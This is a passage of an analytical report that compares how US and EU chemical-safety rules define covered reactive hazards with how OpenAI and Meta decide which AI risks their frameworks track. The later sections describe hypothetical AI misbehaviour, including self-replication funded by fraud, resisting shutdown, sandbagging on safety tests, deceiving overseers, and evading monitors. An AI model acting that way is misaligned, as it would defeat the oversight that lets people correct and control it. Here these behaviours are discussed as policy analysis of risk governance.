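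The CSB attributed the lack of coverage to OSHA and the EPA drawing up their lists without adequately considering reactive hazards. In a statement reposted by TapRooT, an accident-investigation firm, it said that coverage would have required the company to adopt management systems that "could have prevented this incident". Coverage would not have guaranteed safety, as the Concept Sciences case showed, but it would have changed more at Optima Belle than at Morton, which already had a process safety programme. According to AIHA's *CSB Urges EPA, OSHA to Close Regulatory Gap in Explosion Report* (2023), the CSB's final report again urged both agencies to close what it called a "glaring gap".

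### Causes of the delay

Part of the reason is that OSHA's list is in the regulation itself, so the agency has to amend the regulation to add even one chemical. The CSB has asked OSHA to create a formal mechanism for adding chemicals and changing threshold quantities. A change of government can also interrupt the work. OSHA dropped reactive chemicals from its agenda in the first year of George W. Bush's presidency, and moved the whole PSM project to long-term actions in the first year of Donald Trump's second term.

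Procedure does not fully explain why the lists were not extended, because the EPA could complete a rule when it gave the subject priority. It completed three revisions of the RMP rule between 2017 and 2024 and proposed a fourth in 2026, but used none of them to cover reactive hazards.

A more serious difficulty was to write a workable test for mixtures. The CSB considered three approaches in 2002:

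- **A class of "highly reactive substances".** OSHA could cover any substance or mixture above a set heat of reaction, such as 100 calories per gram. This would catch the most likely process faults and accidental mixtures but could miss an unexpected chemical or catalyst.
- **Coverage based on a hazard evaluation.** Experts would evaluate the process, and the rule would apply if they found that a catastrophe was possible. Both the company and the regulator would need considerable expertise.
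- **A safety case.** As in Europe, the company would have to explain to the regulator in detail why its process was safe. The regulator would again need enough expertise to judge the analysis.

The evaluation approach is also somewhat circular, because a company would have to analyse its hazards to find out whether the rule required it to analyse them. To avoid this, the CSB suggested using simpler facts, such as a company's industry or accident history, to decide who must do the evaluation.

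The EPA also argued that the Clean Air Act required it to list substances individually and did not let it regulate classes, which is why it lists flammable chemicals one by one. This legal objection reasonably explains why the EPA did not adopt a general test, but it did not prevent the agency from adding individual reactive chemicals. The technical objection became less persuasive once New Jersey wrote rules for both individual reactive chemicals and groups that become reactive when mixed. By 2022 the CSB was recommending those rules to OSHA as a model.

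Companies objected mainly to the cost. PSM requires a lot of analysis and paperwork, and a broad test could impose that work on many firms whose processes would never cause a disaster. In EHS Today's *CSB Investigation Report 'Disappoints' Paper Industry*, Lawrence Halprin, a lawyer for the paper industry, called the standard "very burdensome" and said the CSB was "jumping the gun" by asking a company to apply it to reactive chemicals before OSHA had decided whether to regulate them. As a partial answer, the CSB suggested exempting companies that could prove that even a reasonable worst case would not be catastrophic, which would also reward them for designing safer plants.

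The trade groups' doubts about the benefits were harder to answer. Companies could estimate the cost of compliance, but nobody had collected the data that supporters of a wider rule needed to show its benefits. The problem recurred in 2026, when the EPA justified its proposal partly by the lack of specific data showing that the requirements reduced accidents. The CSB replied that withdrawing the requirements before companies had fully implemented them would make their effect impossible to measure.

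Industry groups also argued that voluntary measures already worked. Commenting on the EPA's 2022 proposal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) and other business groups wrote that companies had spent decades aligning their own safety practices with the two rules, and that reportable accidents and major incidents were at record lows. This may be good evidence that the rules and voluntary programmes work together at covered sites, but it is weaker evidence about unlisted chemicals because the EPA's accident-reporting requirement applies to covered processes.

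Voluntary programmes were sometimes enforced. The National Association of Chemical Distributors expelled 20 companies in about three years for failing to comply with its safety code. But the CSB found that no industry programme contained specific requirements for managing reactive hazards, and an association can expel only its own members. Guidance also depends on companies choosing to use it. According to the trade site TheBigRedGuide, the CSB thought that existing industry guidance on outsourced processing might have prevented the explosion at Optima Belle if the companies had applied it.

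The general duty clause could not easily fill the gap either. To use it, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognises the hazard, often by citing an agreed industry standard. In 2001 OSHA told the CSB that it knew of no such standard for managing reactive hazards. By the time of the CSB's study, the EPA had only once issued an order under its own general duty clause for a reactive hazard.

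### Would a longer list have been enough?

A better-maintained list would have closed part of the gap. Ammonium nitrate had an NFPA rating of 3, which met OSHA's own cut-off, so OSHA could have listed it without a new kind of test. But listing it would probably not have brought West Fertilizer under the PSM standard unless OSHA had also narrowed its exemption for retail facilities. The depot held 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a listed chemical, which was more than three times the threshold quantity, but OSHA treated the depot as an exempt retail facility.

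The compound at Optima Belle is a single substance with a recognised tendency to decompose, so a regulator could have listed it too. More frequent updates to a list of single substances would not have helped at Morton or T2, where the danger came from a combination of ingredients. Even the much longer list the unions proposed would have covered fewer than half the incidents in the CSB's study.

The delay does not by itself show that criteria are better than lists, since OSHA also failed to adopt the criteria the CSB proposed. The advantage of a criterion comes after a regulator adopts it. OSHA's 1992 flashpoint test covers a flammable liquid that a company invents today, if the company holds enough of it, while a new reactive chemical is covered only after another rulemaking. In AI, this advantage matters most where lawmakers write lists of risks into statutes.

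## Chemical rules that use measurements, categories and general duties

OSHA's standard has a measurement-based test for flammable liquids but none for reactive chemicals. Other chemical rules try to cover reactive chemicals by measuring reactivity, sorting substances into hazard categories, or imposing a general duty that applies whether or not a chemical is listed.

### How hot a mixture can make itself

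To judge a reactive mixture, an engineer wants to know how hot it would get if none of its heat escaped. If the reaction releases Q joules per gram, and it takes c joules to warm one gram of the mixture by one kelvin, the temperature rise is

ΔT = Q / c.

Suppose a mixture releases 100 calories per gram, or about 418 joules, and its specific heat, c, is 2 joules per gram per kelvin. The mixture heats itself by about 209 K, so a batch that starts at 60 °C reaches about 269 °C. If the product starts to decompose at 180 °C, the first reaction will set off a second, which may release more heat and gas.

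Now suppose the plant adds solvent with the same heat capacity as the reacting chemicals until those chemicals make up a quarter of the batch. Each gram of the batch then releases about 105 joules, which raises the temperature by about 52 K, to about 112 °C. Both batches contain the same reacting chemicals, so nobody could distinguish the dangerous batch from the safer one using a list of those chemicals' names.

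### Measuring reactivity

Chemists measure the heat of a reaction by calorimetry. The usual screening test is differential scanning calorimetry (DSC), in which a technician steadily warms a tiny sample and records how much heat it gives off at each temperature. The test is fairly cheap, but as the CSB noted in its 2002 study, it does not measure how much gas a reaction produces or how far the pressure rises. It could therefore miss the danger of a decomposition like the one at BP Amoco, which absorbed heat and produced gas.

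If screening shows instability near a plant's planned operating temperatures, industry guidelines recommend adiabatic calorimetry. This test uses a larger sample and lets very little heat escape, so it better matches conditions in a large vessel. It also measures pressure and reaction speed. Speed matters because a plant's cooling system may cope with a large amount of heat if the reaction releases it slowly.

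Small-scale tests can make a mixture look safer than it is. One reason is that the sample's container absorbs some of the heat. Chemists correct for this with a factor called thermal inertia:

φ = 1 + (m_c × c_c) / (m_s × c_s),

where m and c are the mass and heat capacity of the container (subscript c) and the sample (subscript s). The test shows a rise of only ΔT/φ. If the container absorbs as much heat as the sample, φ is 2, and the undiluted mixture above seems to warm by only 105 K. An engineer who forgot the correction would expect it to stop at 165 °C, safely below the decomposition point. In a large vessel, where φ is close to 1, it would reach nearly 269 °C.

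The onset temperature, at which a reaction seems to start, can also be misleading. It is the lowest temperature at which the instrument detects heat, so it depends partly on the instrument. A reaction too slow to detect in a small sample can still overheat a full tank. Under one guideline the CSB cites, a material therefore counts as stable only if its onset temperature is at least 100 °C above the highest temperature the process could reach when something goes wrong. In the example, decomposition starts 120 °C above the normal working temperature but 89 °C below the temperature a runaway reaction would reach.

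A test result also applies only to the sample tested. Testing a dry sample of Napp's powder would not have shown how the powder could react with a little water. For reasons like these, the guidelines say that experienced people should interpret each result individually.

One company that the CSB visited had a database of more than 60,000 reactivity tests, but in a small trade-association survey, only two of ten companies used test data to identify reactive hazards. Companies generally did not share detailed results, citing legal liability, trade secrets and the need for expert interpretation. A rule based on measurements would therefore mean little extra work for some companies and a lot for others.

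### New Jersey's rule for reactive mixtures

The Napp and Morton explosions happened in New Jersey, and in 2003 the state extended its own accident-prevention rules to reactive chemicals. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act Program* (2003) contains the rule and the department's replies to 42 commenters.

The rule has two parts. The first, Group I, is an ordinary list of 30 substances, most with a threshold of 2,500 pounds. Sodium hydrosulfite is on the list with a threshold of 5,000 pounds. Napp was blending 5,400 pounds of it, so the rule would have applied.

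Group II covers mixtures. It applies when a company intentionally mixes substances in a process vessel and the mixture meets three conditions:

- **Functional group.** At least one ingredient, product or by-product contains a listed functional group, an arrangement of atoms that makes molecules react in a characteristic way. The list has 43 entries, including peroxides and azides.
- **Heat of reaction.** The mixture can release at least 100 calories per gram.
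- **Quantity.** The vessel is large enough to hold the threshold quantity, which falls as the heat of reaction rises.

The 2003 thresholds were:

| Heat of reaction (calories per gram) | Threshold (pounds) |
|---|---|
| 100 to under 200 | 13,100 |
| 200 to under 300 | 8,700 |
| 300 to under 400 | 6,500 |
| 400 to under 500 | 5,200 |
| 500 to under 600 | 4,400 |
| 600 to under 700 | 3,700 |
| 700 to under 800 | 3,300 |
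| 800 to under 900 | 2,900 |
| 900 to under 1,000 | 2,600 |
| 1,000 or more | 2,400 |

In every row but the last, the threshold multiplied by the top of the heat range is about 2.6 million, so the total heat in the vessel is roughly constant, at about the energy of 1.2 tonnes of TNT. According to the CSB, the state drafted the rule to cover quantities that could produce a pressure wave of 2.3 pounds per square inch 100 metres away, the median distance from regulated processes to the edge of the property. New Jersey thus turned an outcome, a blast that could hurt the public, into a criterion that a company can check. The conversion is imperfect because half of those processes were closer to the boundary than that. Unions and environmental groups asked the department to use the actual distance at such sites for the Group I thresholds, but it kept one figure for all sites.

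Two commenters called the cut-off of 100 calories per gram arbitrary. The department replied that the NFPA uses the same figure to mark substances that react violently with water, and that this much heat could raise the temperature of a vessel's contents enough to cause decomposition or a runaway reaction. The worked example supports the second argument, although how much heat is dangerous also depends on the starting temperature and on how the mixture behaves when hot.

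The rule could probably have covered Morton too. One of Morton's raw materials, ortho-nitrochlorobenzene, contains a listed functional group. A 2,000-gallon vessel holds about 16,700 pounds of a liquid as dense as water, which is above the highest threshold, so the rule would have applied at any heat of reaction above 100 calories per gram. The 1,000-gallon vessels that Morton used earlier hold about 8,300 pounds, so the heat of reaction would have had to be at least 300 calories per gram. An increase in scale can therefore bring a process under this rule, but not under a list of names alone.

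Group II would still have missed other accidents. It covers only intentional mixtures, and the driver at Whitehall Leather mixed two chemicals by accident. It also covers only reactions that release heat, which excludes the reaction at BP Amoco. It depends on a list of functional groups, which the department took from the 1999 edition of *Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards*. Commenters proposed several more groups, some of which had appeared in earlier editions. The department acknowledged other reactive hazards but said it was concentrating on the hazards that posed the greatest risk to the public.

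The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Extraordinarily hazardous substance list*, as it stood in September 2024, excludes solvents and other non-reacting substances from the heat calculation, so both batches in the worked example would score 100 calories per gram. The code also applies the threshold as if reactive ingredients filled the whole vessel. A company cannot avoid the rule by promising to use less, because the department had found from accident reports that such promises often fail under unusual conditions. The test is therefore less precise than the chemistry allows, but a plant cannot avoid it by planning to add solvent that an operator might later leave out.

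### Objections, costs and results in New Jersey

A commenter from DuPont thought the rule relied too much on a list and wanted a performance-based approach. Several others, including a state chemical industry group, said that the rule's use of functional groups departed from the list that the legislature had intended. The New Jersey Revised Statutes (2023) require a list that matches substances to dangerous quantities. The department argued that its table met this requirement, and that listing every hazardous combination would have produced an extremely long list with unreliable thresholds. This shows that a duty to keep a list need not mean naming every chemical, although the EPA works under a different statute and might not be able to do the same.

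Even the conventional part of the rule had an error in the department's draft, which listed peracetic acid at concentrations below 40%. That would have covered common sanitisers, which contain 5–15%, and left out the unstable concentrations above 56%. After a commenter objected, the department changed the entry to cover only concentrations above 56%.

Pigment makers complained that the functional groups would cover stable dyes used in ink, food and cosmetics. The heat test excludes such products if the company shows that they are stable, using published data, calculations or tests. Industry commenters said that many companies would have to test 20 or more process streams at $3,000 each, for a total of at least $60,000. In response, the department accepted DSC, which costs $500 to $1,000 a test, although a company found to be covered might then need a fuller test costing about $2,500. PFFC's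 *EPA Considering NJ Model for Regulating Reactive Chemicals* reports that industry officials warned the EPA that rules like New Jersey's would be extremely burdensome, particularly for small businesses.

The department expected the change to extend the rule to about 40 more facilities. Industry commenters thought the estimate was too low, while unions thought a rule that covered so few sites was too weak. In 2003 the state exempted Group I substances that contained enough of an inhibitor, a chemical that suppresses the reaction, even though unions had warned that inhibitors were unreliable. By 2024 it had removed the exemption.

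Evidence of the New Jersey rule's results is harder to find than evidence of its costs. ISHN's *New Jersey officials target reactive hazards* (2003) reported that the CSB chair had praised the rule, but this was more than a year before newly covered companies had to comply. According to Primatech, OSHA was still asking employers a decade later whether the programme had been effective.

### The EU's Seveso Directive

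In 1976 a chemical reactor near Seveso, Italy, released dioxin. The European directive on major chemical accidents, first adopted in 1982, is named after the town. It combines a list of named substances with hazard categories such as "toxic" and "explosive". According to legalblog.ie's *Major Accident Hazards [EU]*, the second version, Seveso II, cut the number of named substances from 180 to 50 but broadened the scope by adding categories.

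The European Union's general system for classifying chemicals determines which category a substance belongs to, so lawmakers do not have to name each substance in the directive. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), has categories for some reactive hazards, including substances that give off flammable gas on contact with water. A site that holds 100 tonnes of those substances must meet the directive's lower-tier requirements, and the upper-tier requirements apply at 500 tonnes.

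Named substances have their own thresholds, which operators must use even if the substance also belongs to a category, according to the version of the annex published by the European Union (2012). The list therefore mainly adjusts the category thresholds, whereas a chemical missing from OSHA's list may not be covered at all.

The directive also covers dangerous substances that an accident is likely to produce, which matters for reactive hazards because harmless-looking ingredients can form a toxic gas. Even so, accidents at Baia Mare, Enschede and Toulouse led the EU to change the scope of Seveso II within a few years after it took effect in 1999.

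In January 2000, a dam holding mining waste burst at Baia Mare, Romania, and released cyanide into the Tisza river. Romania was not yet an EU member, but the accident exposed a gap in the Seveso II directive. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)624* (2001) explains that the directive excluded mining and waste landfill. A regulator could treat a waste pond as part of the mine or as a separate landfill, and could argue either way that the directive didn't apply. The Commission had kept these exclusions in Seveso II while acknowledging that the activities had "a major accident potential". The exclusions applied however dangerous the substance was, so the categories did not cause the gap.

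In May 2000, explosions at a fireworks depot in Enschede, the Netherlands, killed 22 people and injured almost 1,000. Seveso II covered fireworks, but it classified explosives by how easily they ignite. The system used for road transport also distinguishes fireworks that can all explode at once from those that mainly cause a fire, which is a better guide to the likely damage. Seveso II also left unclear whether its thresholds referred to the weight of the whole firework or only of the explosive inside. As a result, officials could conclude that the directive did not cover the depot. As with the flashpoint test for oily rags, the drafters had measured a real property but not the one that mattered most.

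In September 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France, killing about 30 people. The Commission said the directive had "fully covered" the site, so a gap in scope cannot explain the accident. But the explosion drew attention to ammonium nitrate that manufacturers had rejected or customers had returned.

The European Union's *Directive 2003/105/EC* (2003) addressed all three. It extended the rules to chemical processing at mines and many of the associated waste ponds, and it adopted the transport classification for explosives. It also created a separate entry for substandard ammonium nitrate, with a lower threshold of 10 tonnes, compared with 1,250 tonnes for ordinary fertiliser grade. HSE's *The Amendment Directive*, a summary by the British safety regulator, notes that the directive also raised the thresholds for all the listed carcinogens, after an expert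 group had found the old threshold of 1 kilogram far too low for most of them.

Member states had until July 2005 to apply the changes, about five years after Enschede. That was slow, though still faster than OSHA, which has not changed its list in more than thirty years. The European experience suggests that categories reduce the need for revisions but don't remove it, because someone still has to choose the right properties, thresholds and exclusions. The Commission objected to extending safety law "only after accidents have happened", although it was proposing these extensions after accidents.

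The 2003 directive also requires the operator to provisionally classify an unclassified substance, such as waste, if its potential to cause a major accident under the conditions at the site is equivalent to that of a classified substance. This is close to an outcome-based definition, and it works only if somebody notices the potential.

### The general duty clauses

US law also has two general duty clauses that can apply to unlisted reactive chemicals. The workplace clause, in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that:

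- a condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard to employees;
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
- the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm; and
- there was a feasible way to eliminate or substantially reduce it.

The general duty clause covers only recognised hazards, so it is narrower than a purely outcome-based definition. At Napp, OSHA could have pointed out that managers knew the ingredients reacted with water. Morton would have been a harder case, because the people who analysed the process had not been told about the decomposition. Recognition by the industry can substitute for an employer's own knowledge, but OSHA had no agreed standard on reactive hazards to cite. Without one, it was also harder to show what precaution would have been feasible.

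The Clean Air Act's general duty clause, which the EPA enforces, is broader in some ways. It requires owners to identify hazards using "appropriate hazard assessment techniques", design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release. Owners must therefore look for hazards as well as control those they know about. The clause applies to extremely hazardous substances whether or not they are listed, and the CSB notes that the EPA isn't limited to hazards that industry standards address.

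As written, this clause closes much of the coverage gap. The EPA can order a company to act when the agency finds an imminent and substantial danger. But by 2002 it had issued only one such order for a reactive hazard, which suggests that companies had little reason to expect one before an accident. That count excludes penalties after accidents, so it is not a full record of enforcement.

The CSB did not think the general duty clauses made a wider PSM standard or RMP rule unnecessary, mainly because there was no industry standard of good practice to support enforcement. Under the PSM standard, by contrast, an inspector can cite a covered company before an accident for failing to analyse its process. A general duty clause could work much better if industry first agreed on good practice, because OSHA could then use that standard to show that a hazard was recognised and to identify feasible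 precautions.

### The CSB's options

The CSB considered three ways to decide which reactive processes OSHA should cover: a heat-of-reaction test, a hazard evaluation and a European-style safety case. It did not choose among them. It found general agreement that the number and range of reactive hazards covered by the two federal rules were a concern, but no agreement on whether regulation, voluntary programmes or both would solve the problem.

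The heat test was the simplest, and the CSB suggested that OSHA could combine it with a measure of pressure. Its final recommendations also mentioned toxic gas as a possible criterion. This criterion would help with accidents like the one at Whitehall Leather, where the gas was the danger, but only if the rule also covered accidental mixtures.

The hazard evaluation and the safety case could consider the whole process, including equipment and nearby buildings, but both still need a rule for which companies must do them. The CSB noted that in Europe, a company has to write a safety case only if its chemicals are on a list or belong to a class of flammable substances.

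The CSB and New Jersey disagreed about exemptions. Under the CSB's proposal, a company could have pointed to containment, blast walls or emergency relief systems to show that its process would not cause a catastrophe. New Jersey refused when companies asked for a similar exemption, arguing that safeguards work only if somebody maintains them. New Jersey's argument is stronger for equipment such as relief valves, which can fail or block, but the CSB's proposal makes more sense where the process contains too little energy to do serious harm.

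The same chapter proposed requiring companies already covered by the rules to gather all existing information on reactivity, including test results, and to consider how fast a reaction could release heat and what contamination might do. These requirements address what went wrong at Morton, which a change in scope alone would not have fixed.

### The missing comparison

New Jersey makes companies pay for tests or calculations before they know whether the rule applies. Seveso relies largely on classifications that suppliers already need for labels and transport, so it is cheaper to apply, but it accounts less well for what happens inside a particular vessel. The general duty clauses require no test to establish coverage, but companies can't be sure how much they must do to comply, and regulators must prove each case.

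It is much less clear which approach prevents the most accidents. When the European Commission proposed a replacement for Seveso II in 2010, it said the existing directive covered around 10,000 establishments and had been "instrumental" in reducing the likelihood and consequences of accidents. That may be true, but the Commission was assessing its own law. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare accident rates for similar processes inside and outside the rules, or before and after a change in scope.

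New Jersey alone probably has too few sites to show whether its rule reduces accidents. Suppose the rule covered 40 more sites, each of which would otherwise have had a serious reactive accident once a century on average. Together they would have had about four accidents in a decade without the rule, and about two if the rule halved the risk. But even if the rule had no effect, about 24% of decades would have two or fewer accidents by chance.

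A national rule would produce more data only if someone collected it. OSHA already required covered companies to investigate serious incidents and write reports, but not to submit them. The CSB suggested making submission mandatory, which would have helped OSHA track reactive accidents at covered sites. Measuring the effect of a wider scope would also require reports from the sites the rules left out.

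## How AI developers choose which hazards to cover

OSHA, the EPA and New Jersey decided which chemicals their rules covered, and companies had to comply. AI developers write their own frameworks, so the company that decides which hazards to cover must also pay to test for them, and may have to delay a product if it finds one. As of late 2026, the frameworks of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all contain some kind of list, but they differ in how a hazard gets onto the list and what happens once it is there.

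### OpenAI's entry criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated April 15, 2025. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on legal requirements, it called the framework the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses the three categories from 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

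OpenAI calls these tracked categories. It tests for them before each major release and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm.
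- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools available without frontier AI, for example those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

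Taken together, "plausible" and "severe" amount to an outcome-based definition. The other three criteria narrow it. In the notation of the first section, OpenAI tracks x if

(H(x, r) ≥ S for some credible route r) and M(x) and N(x) and I(x),

where M, N and I stand for measurable, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

The fixed year in the "net new" criterion is a useful precaution. If OpenAI compared each model with the tools available a month earlier, a series of small improvements could add up to a large danger without any one of them counting as new.

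The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and that people can still correct. Process safety rules make a similar division, with OSHA handling daily exposure to toxic substances separately. OpenAI also handles persuasion risks outside the framework, arguing that they do not fit the criteria and that many of them need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI uses judgment in applying its criteria for listing hazards. It describes the process as a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and on outside experts. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the threat models, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

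### A hazard that nobody can yet measure

One hazard that OpenAI takes seriously but does not track is autonomous replication and adaptation. The company defines this as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, all without using abilities from the tracked categories. The framework gives OpenAI's conclusion but no verdict on each criterion, so the assessment below is only an illustration:

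- **Plausible: probably yes.** A model might copy itself onto rented servers, pay for them through online fraud, and use the profits to rent more.
- **Severe: possibly.** If each copy stole $1 million a year, 200,000 copies would steal $200 billion a year. It is much less clear that so many copies could find enough victims and servers.
- **Net new: yes.** Computer worms copied themselves long before 2021, and some earned money for the criminals who released them, but they could not devise a new plan when somebody blocked the old one.
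- **Instantaneous or irremediable: uncertain.** Losses from fraud would build up over months. They would be irremediable only if nobody could find and shut down the copies, which depends on banks, server companies and police as well as on the model.
- **Measurable: not yet.** A developer can test whether a model can rent a server or install its own software. The harm depends on whether the copies could survive for months while people tried to remove them, and nobody can safely run that test in full.

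OpenAI concluded that the threat models for this hazard were "not yet sufficiently mature" for it to be a tracked category. It made it a research category instead. There are four others:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means performing differently on safety tests than in real use;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model; and
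- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a hazard left off the tracked list for reasons other than how much harm it could cause. OpenAI does not track them, although one could kill thousands of people. OpenAI says this is partly because building one requires scarce materials and equipment, and partly because the company cannot fully study the subject without classified information. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons.

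The EPA gave much the same reason for leaving reactivity out of its listing criteria in 1994. OpenAI's research categories improve on that because the company commits to developing threat models and tests for them and to sharing summaries where feasible. But it promises only periodic reviews and sets no deadline for having a test, and the research categories have no capability thresholds. If a model became able to replicate itself but stayed below every threshold in the tracked categories, those categories would not require OpenAI to hold it back.

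Without a test for a hazard, a company cannot say in advance when a safeguard becomes necessary, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its word. But requiring a test makes a hazard more likely to be left out when little is known about it. OpenAI takes the opposite approach to uncertainty when it suspects a model of sandbagging. If it cannot get the model to perform at its full ability, it can assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. A developer could likewise assume that a model has an unmeasured dangerous ability until there is evidence that it does not, although it would then need some other way to avoid restricting every model it makes.

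### What tracking triggers

Each tracked category has two thresholds. A capability is "High" if it significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind with no ready precedent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's ratings for its strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which appear in the last column:

| Category | High | Critical | GPT-6.2 Astra |
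|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | High |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Critical |
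| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | High |

At the High level in biology, OpenAI requires stronger security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. At the High level in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model acting harmfully when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. For High self-improvement, the table of thresholds lists only stronger security. At the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

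OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold for the first time in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was over the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then judged them sufficient.

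OpenAI accepted delays to a valuable product, which is reasonable evidence that being on the list matters. The company also treats uncertainty differently inside and outside its tracked categories. It acted on Astra when it could not rule out the danger, but it has no threshold to act on for autonomous replication because there is no mature threat model.

The 2021 baseline keeps a hazard in scope as AI tools become common, but the safeguards OpenAI requires for it can still change. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

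### Meta's outcomes and scenarios

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a policy that OpenAI credits as a partial source for its own criteria. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes instead of capabilities, arguing that the disasters people want to prevent stay much the same while AI models' abilities change with each generation.

Meta requires an outcome to meet four criteria to be in scope: it must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta treats measurability as part of "plausible", which requires at least one threat scenario that the company can simulate, rather than as a separate criterion. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses for "catastrophic". Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will fail the criteria because they unfold gradually or people can partly remedy them, and it leaves those to its other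 safety processes.

Meta works from each outcome to a test in several steps. For one of its cybersecurity outcomes they are:

1. **Outcome.** AI makes it substantially easier or cheaper to carry out a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
2. **Threat scenario.** An attacker uses AI to break into an organisation with typical defences, for example to hold its data to ransom, at much lower cost than would otherwise be possible.
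3. **Enabling capabilities.** The model can plan and carry out a whole intrusion without detection, write convincing personalised phishing messages in bulk, or create malicious software that evades common defences.
4. **Tests.** Meta gives the model simple hacking puzzles and then, if it does well, realistic company networks to attack.

The simple puzzles have a definite cut-off. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each puzzle and moves on to harder tests if the success rate in any category of puzzle reaches 75%. This is a fairly sensitive trigger. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

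1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 75% when p is only about 13%. Until Meta has finished the harder tests, it treats the model as high risk and does not deploy it in the way it had planned. One example of a high-risk result is breaking into a realistic company network at least once in ten attempts without setting off a standard alarm.

Like New Jersey's heat threshold for reactive mixtures, these tests turn an outcome into something a company can measure. They cover only the routes to harm their designers anticipated.

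Meta's method still depends on a list. A purely outcome-based definition would cover any credible route to an outcome, but Meta's thresholds apply only if a model could substantially contribute to, or uniquely enable, a threat scenario that Meta has written down. There are currently 12 scenarios, grouped under eight outcomes in three domains: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. None involves a radiological weapon, so a model that could help somebody build one would not reach a threshold on that account until Meta added a scenario.

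Meta expects its list to be incomplete. It acknowledges "unknown unknowns" in a footnote, and it commits to holding periodic workshops with experts and adding any risk that meets its four criteria, including risks revealed by incidents and near misses. One part of the critical threshold also refers to new catastrophic risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". This wording could justify caution about risks that Meta doesn't understand, but the same sentence applies to models that would uniquely enable a threat scenario, so it may not help with a danger for which Meta has no scenario.

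### Covering many harms through a common failure

Meta uses a different method for loss of control, which it defines as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. It lists two failures that many such disasters would have to involve, rather than trying to predict what the system would do once out of control. People could lose the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or to monitor its behaviour during operation. The scenarios include a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, and AI development that moves faster than a company can evaluate the results.

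A chemical rule could do the same by covering any reactor that would explode if its cooling failed, whatever was inside it. This approach is probably the best idea in the framework for dealing with unfamiliar hazards, because it can cover a harm that nobody has described. It assumes that losing control would eventually lead to catastrophe, which Meta states openly, and that the catastrophe would involve one of the two listed outcomes. If a company could see exactly what its model was doing but could no longer stop it, neither outcome would describe the problem. Meta chose these two partly because it could identify and measure the paths to them, so a form of the measurability test applies here too.

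The two companies' lists also differ more than their criteria do. Meta has an outcome for large-scale fraud and scams, while OpenAI has no tracked category for fraud. Meta treats a model that evades its monitors as a threat scenario with thresholds. OpenAI puts undermining safeguards in a research category, although it can require stronger protection against this once a model is High or Critical in a tracked category. OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a hazard in its own right, while Meta treats rapid AI research as a way for developers to lose control. Some of these differences are only in how the companies divide up the same dangers. But companies applying nearly the same criteria can reasonably disagree about whether a hazard meets them, and each company's judgment determines what its framework covers.

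### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

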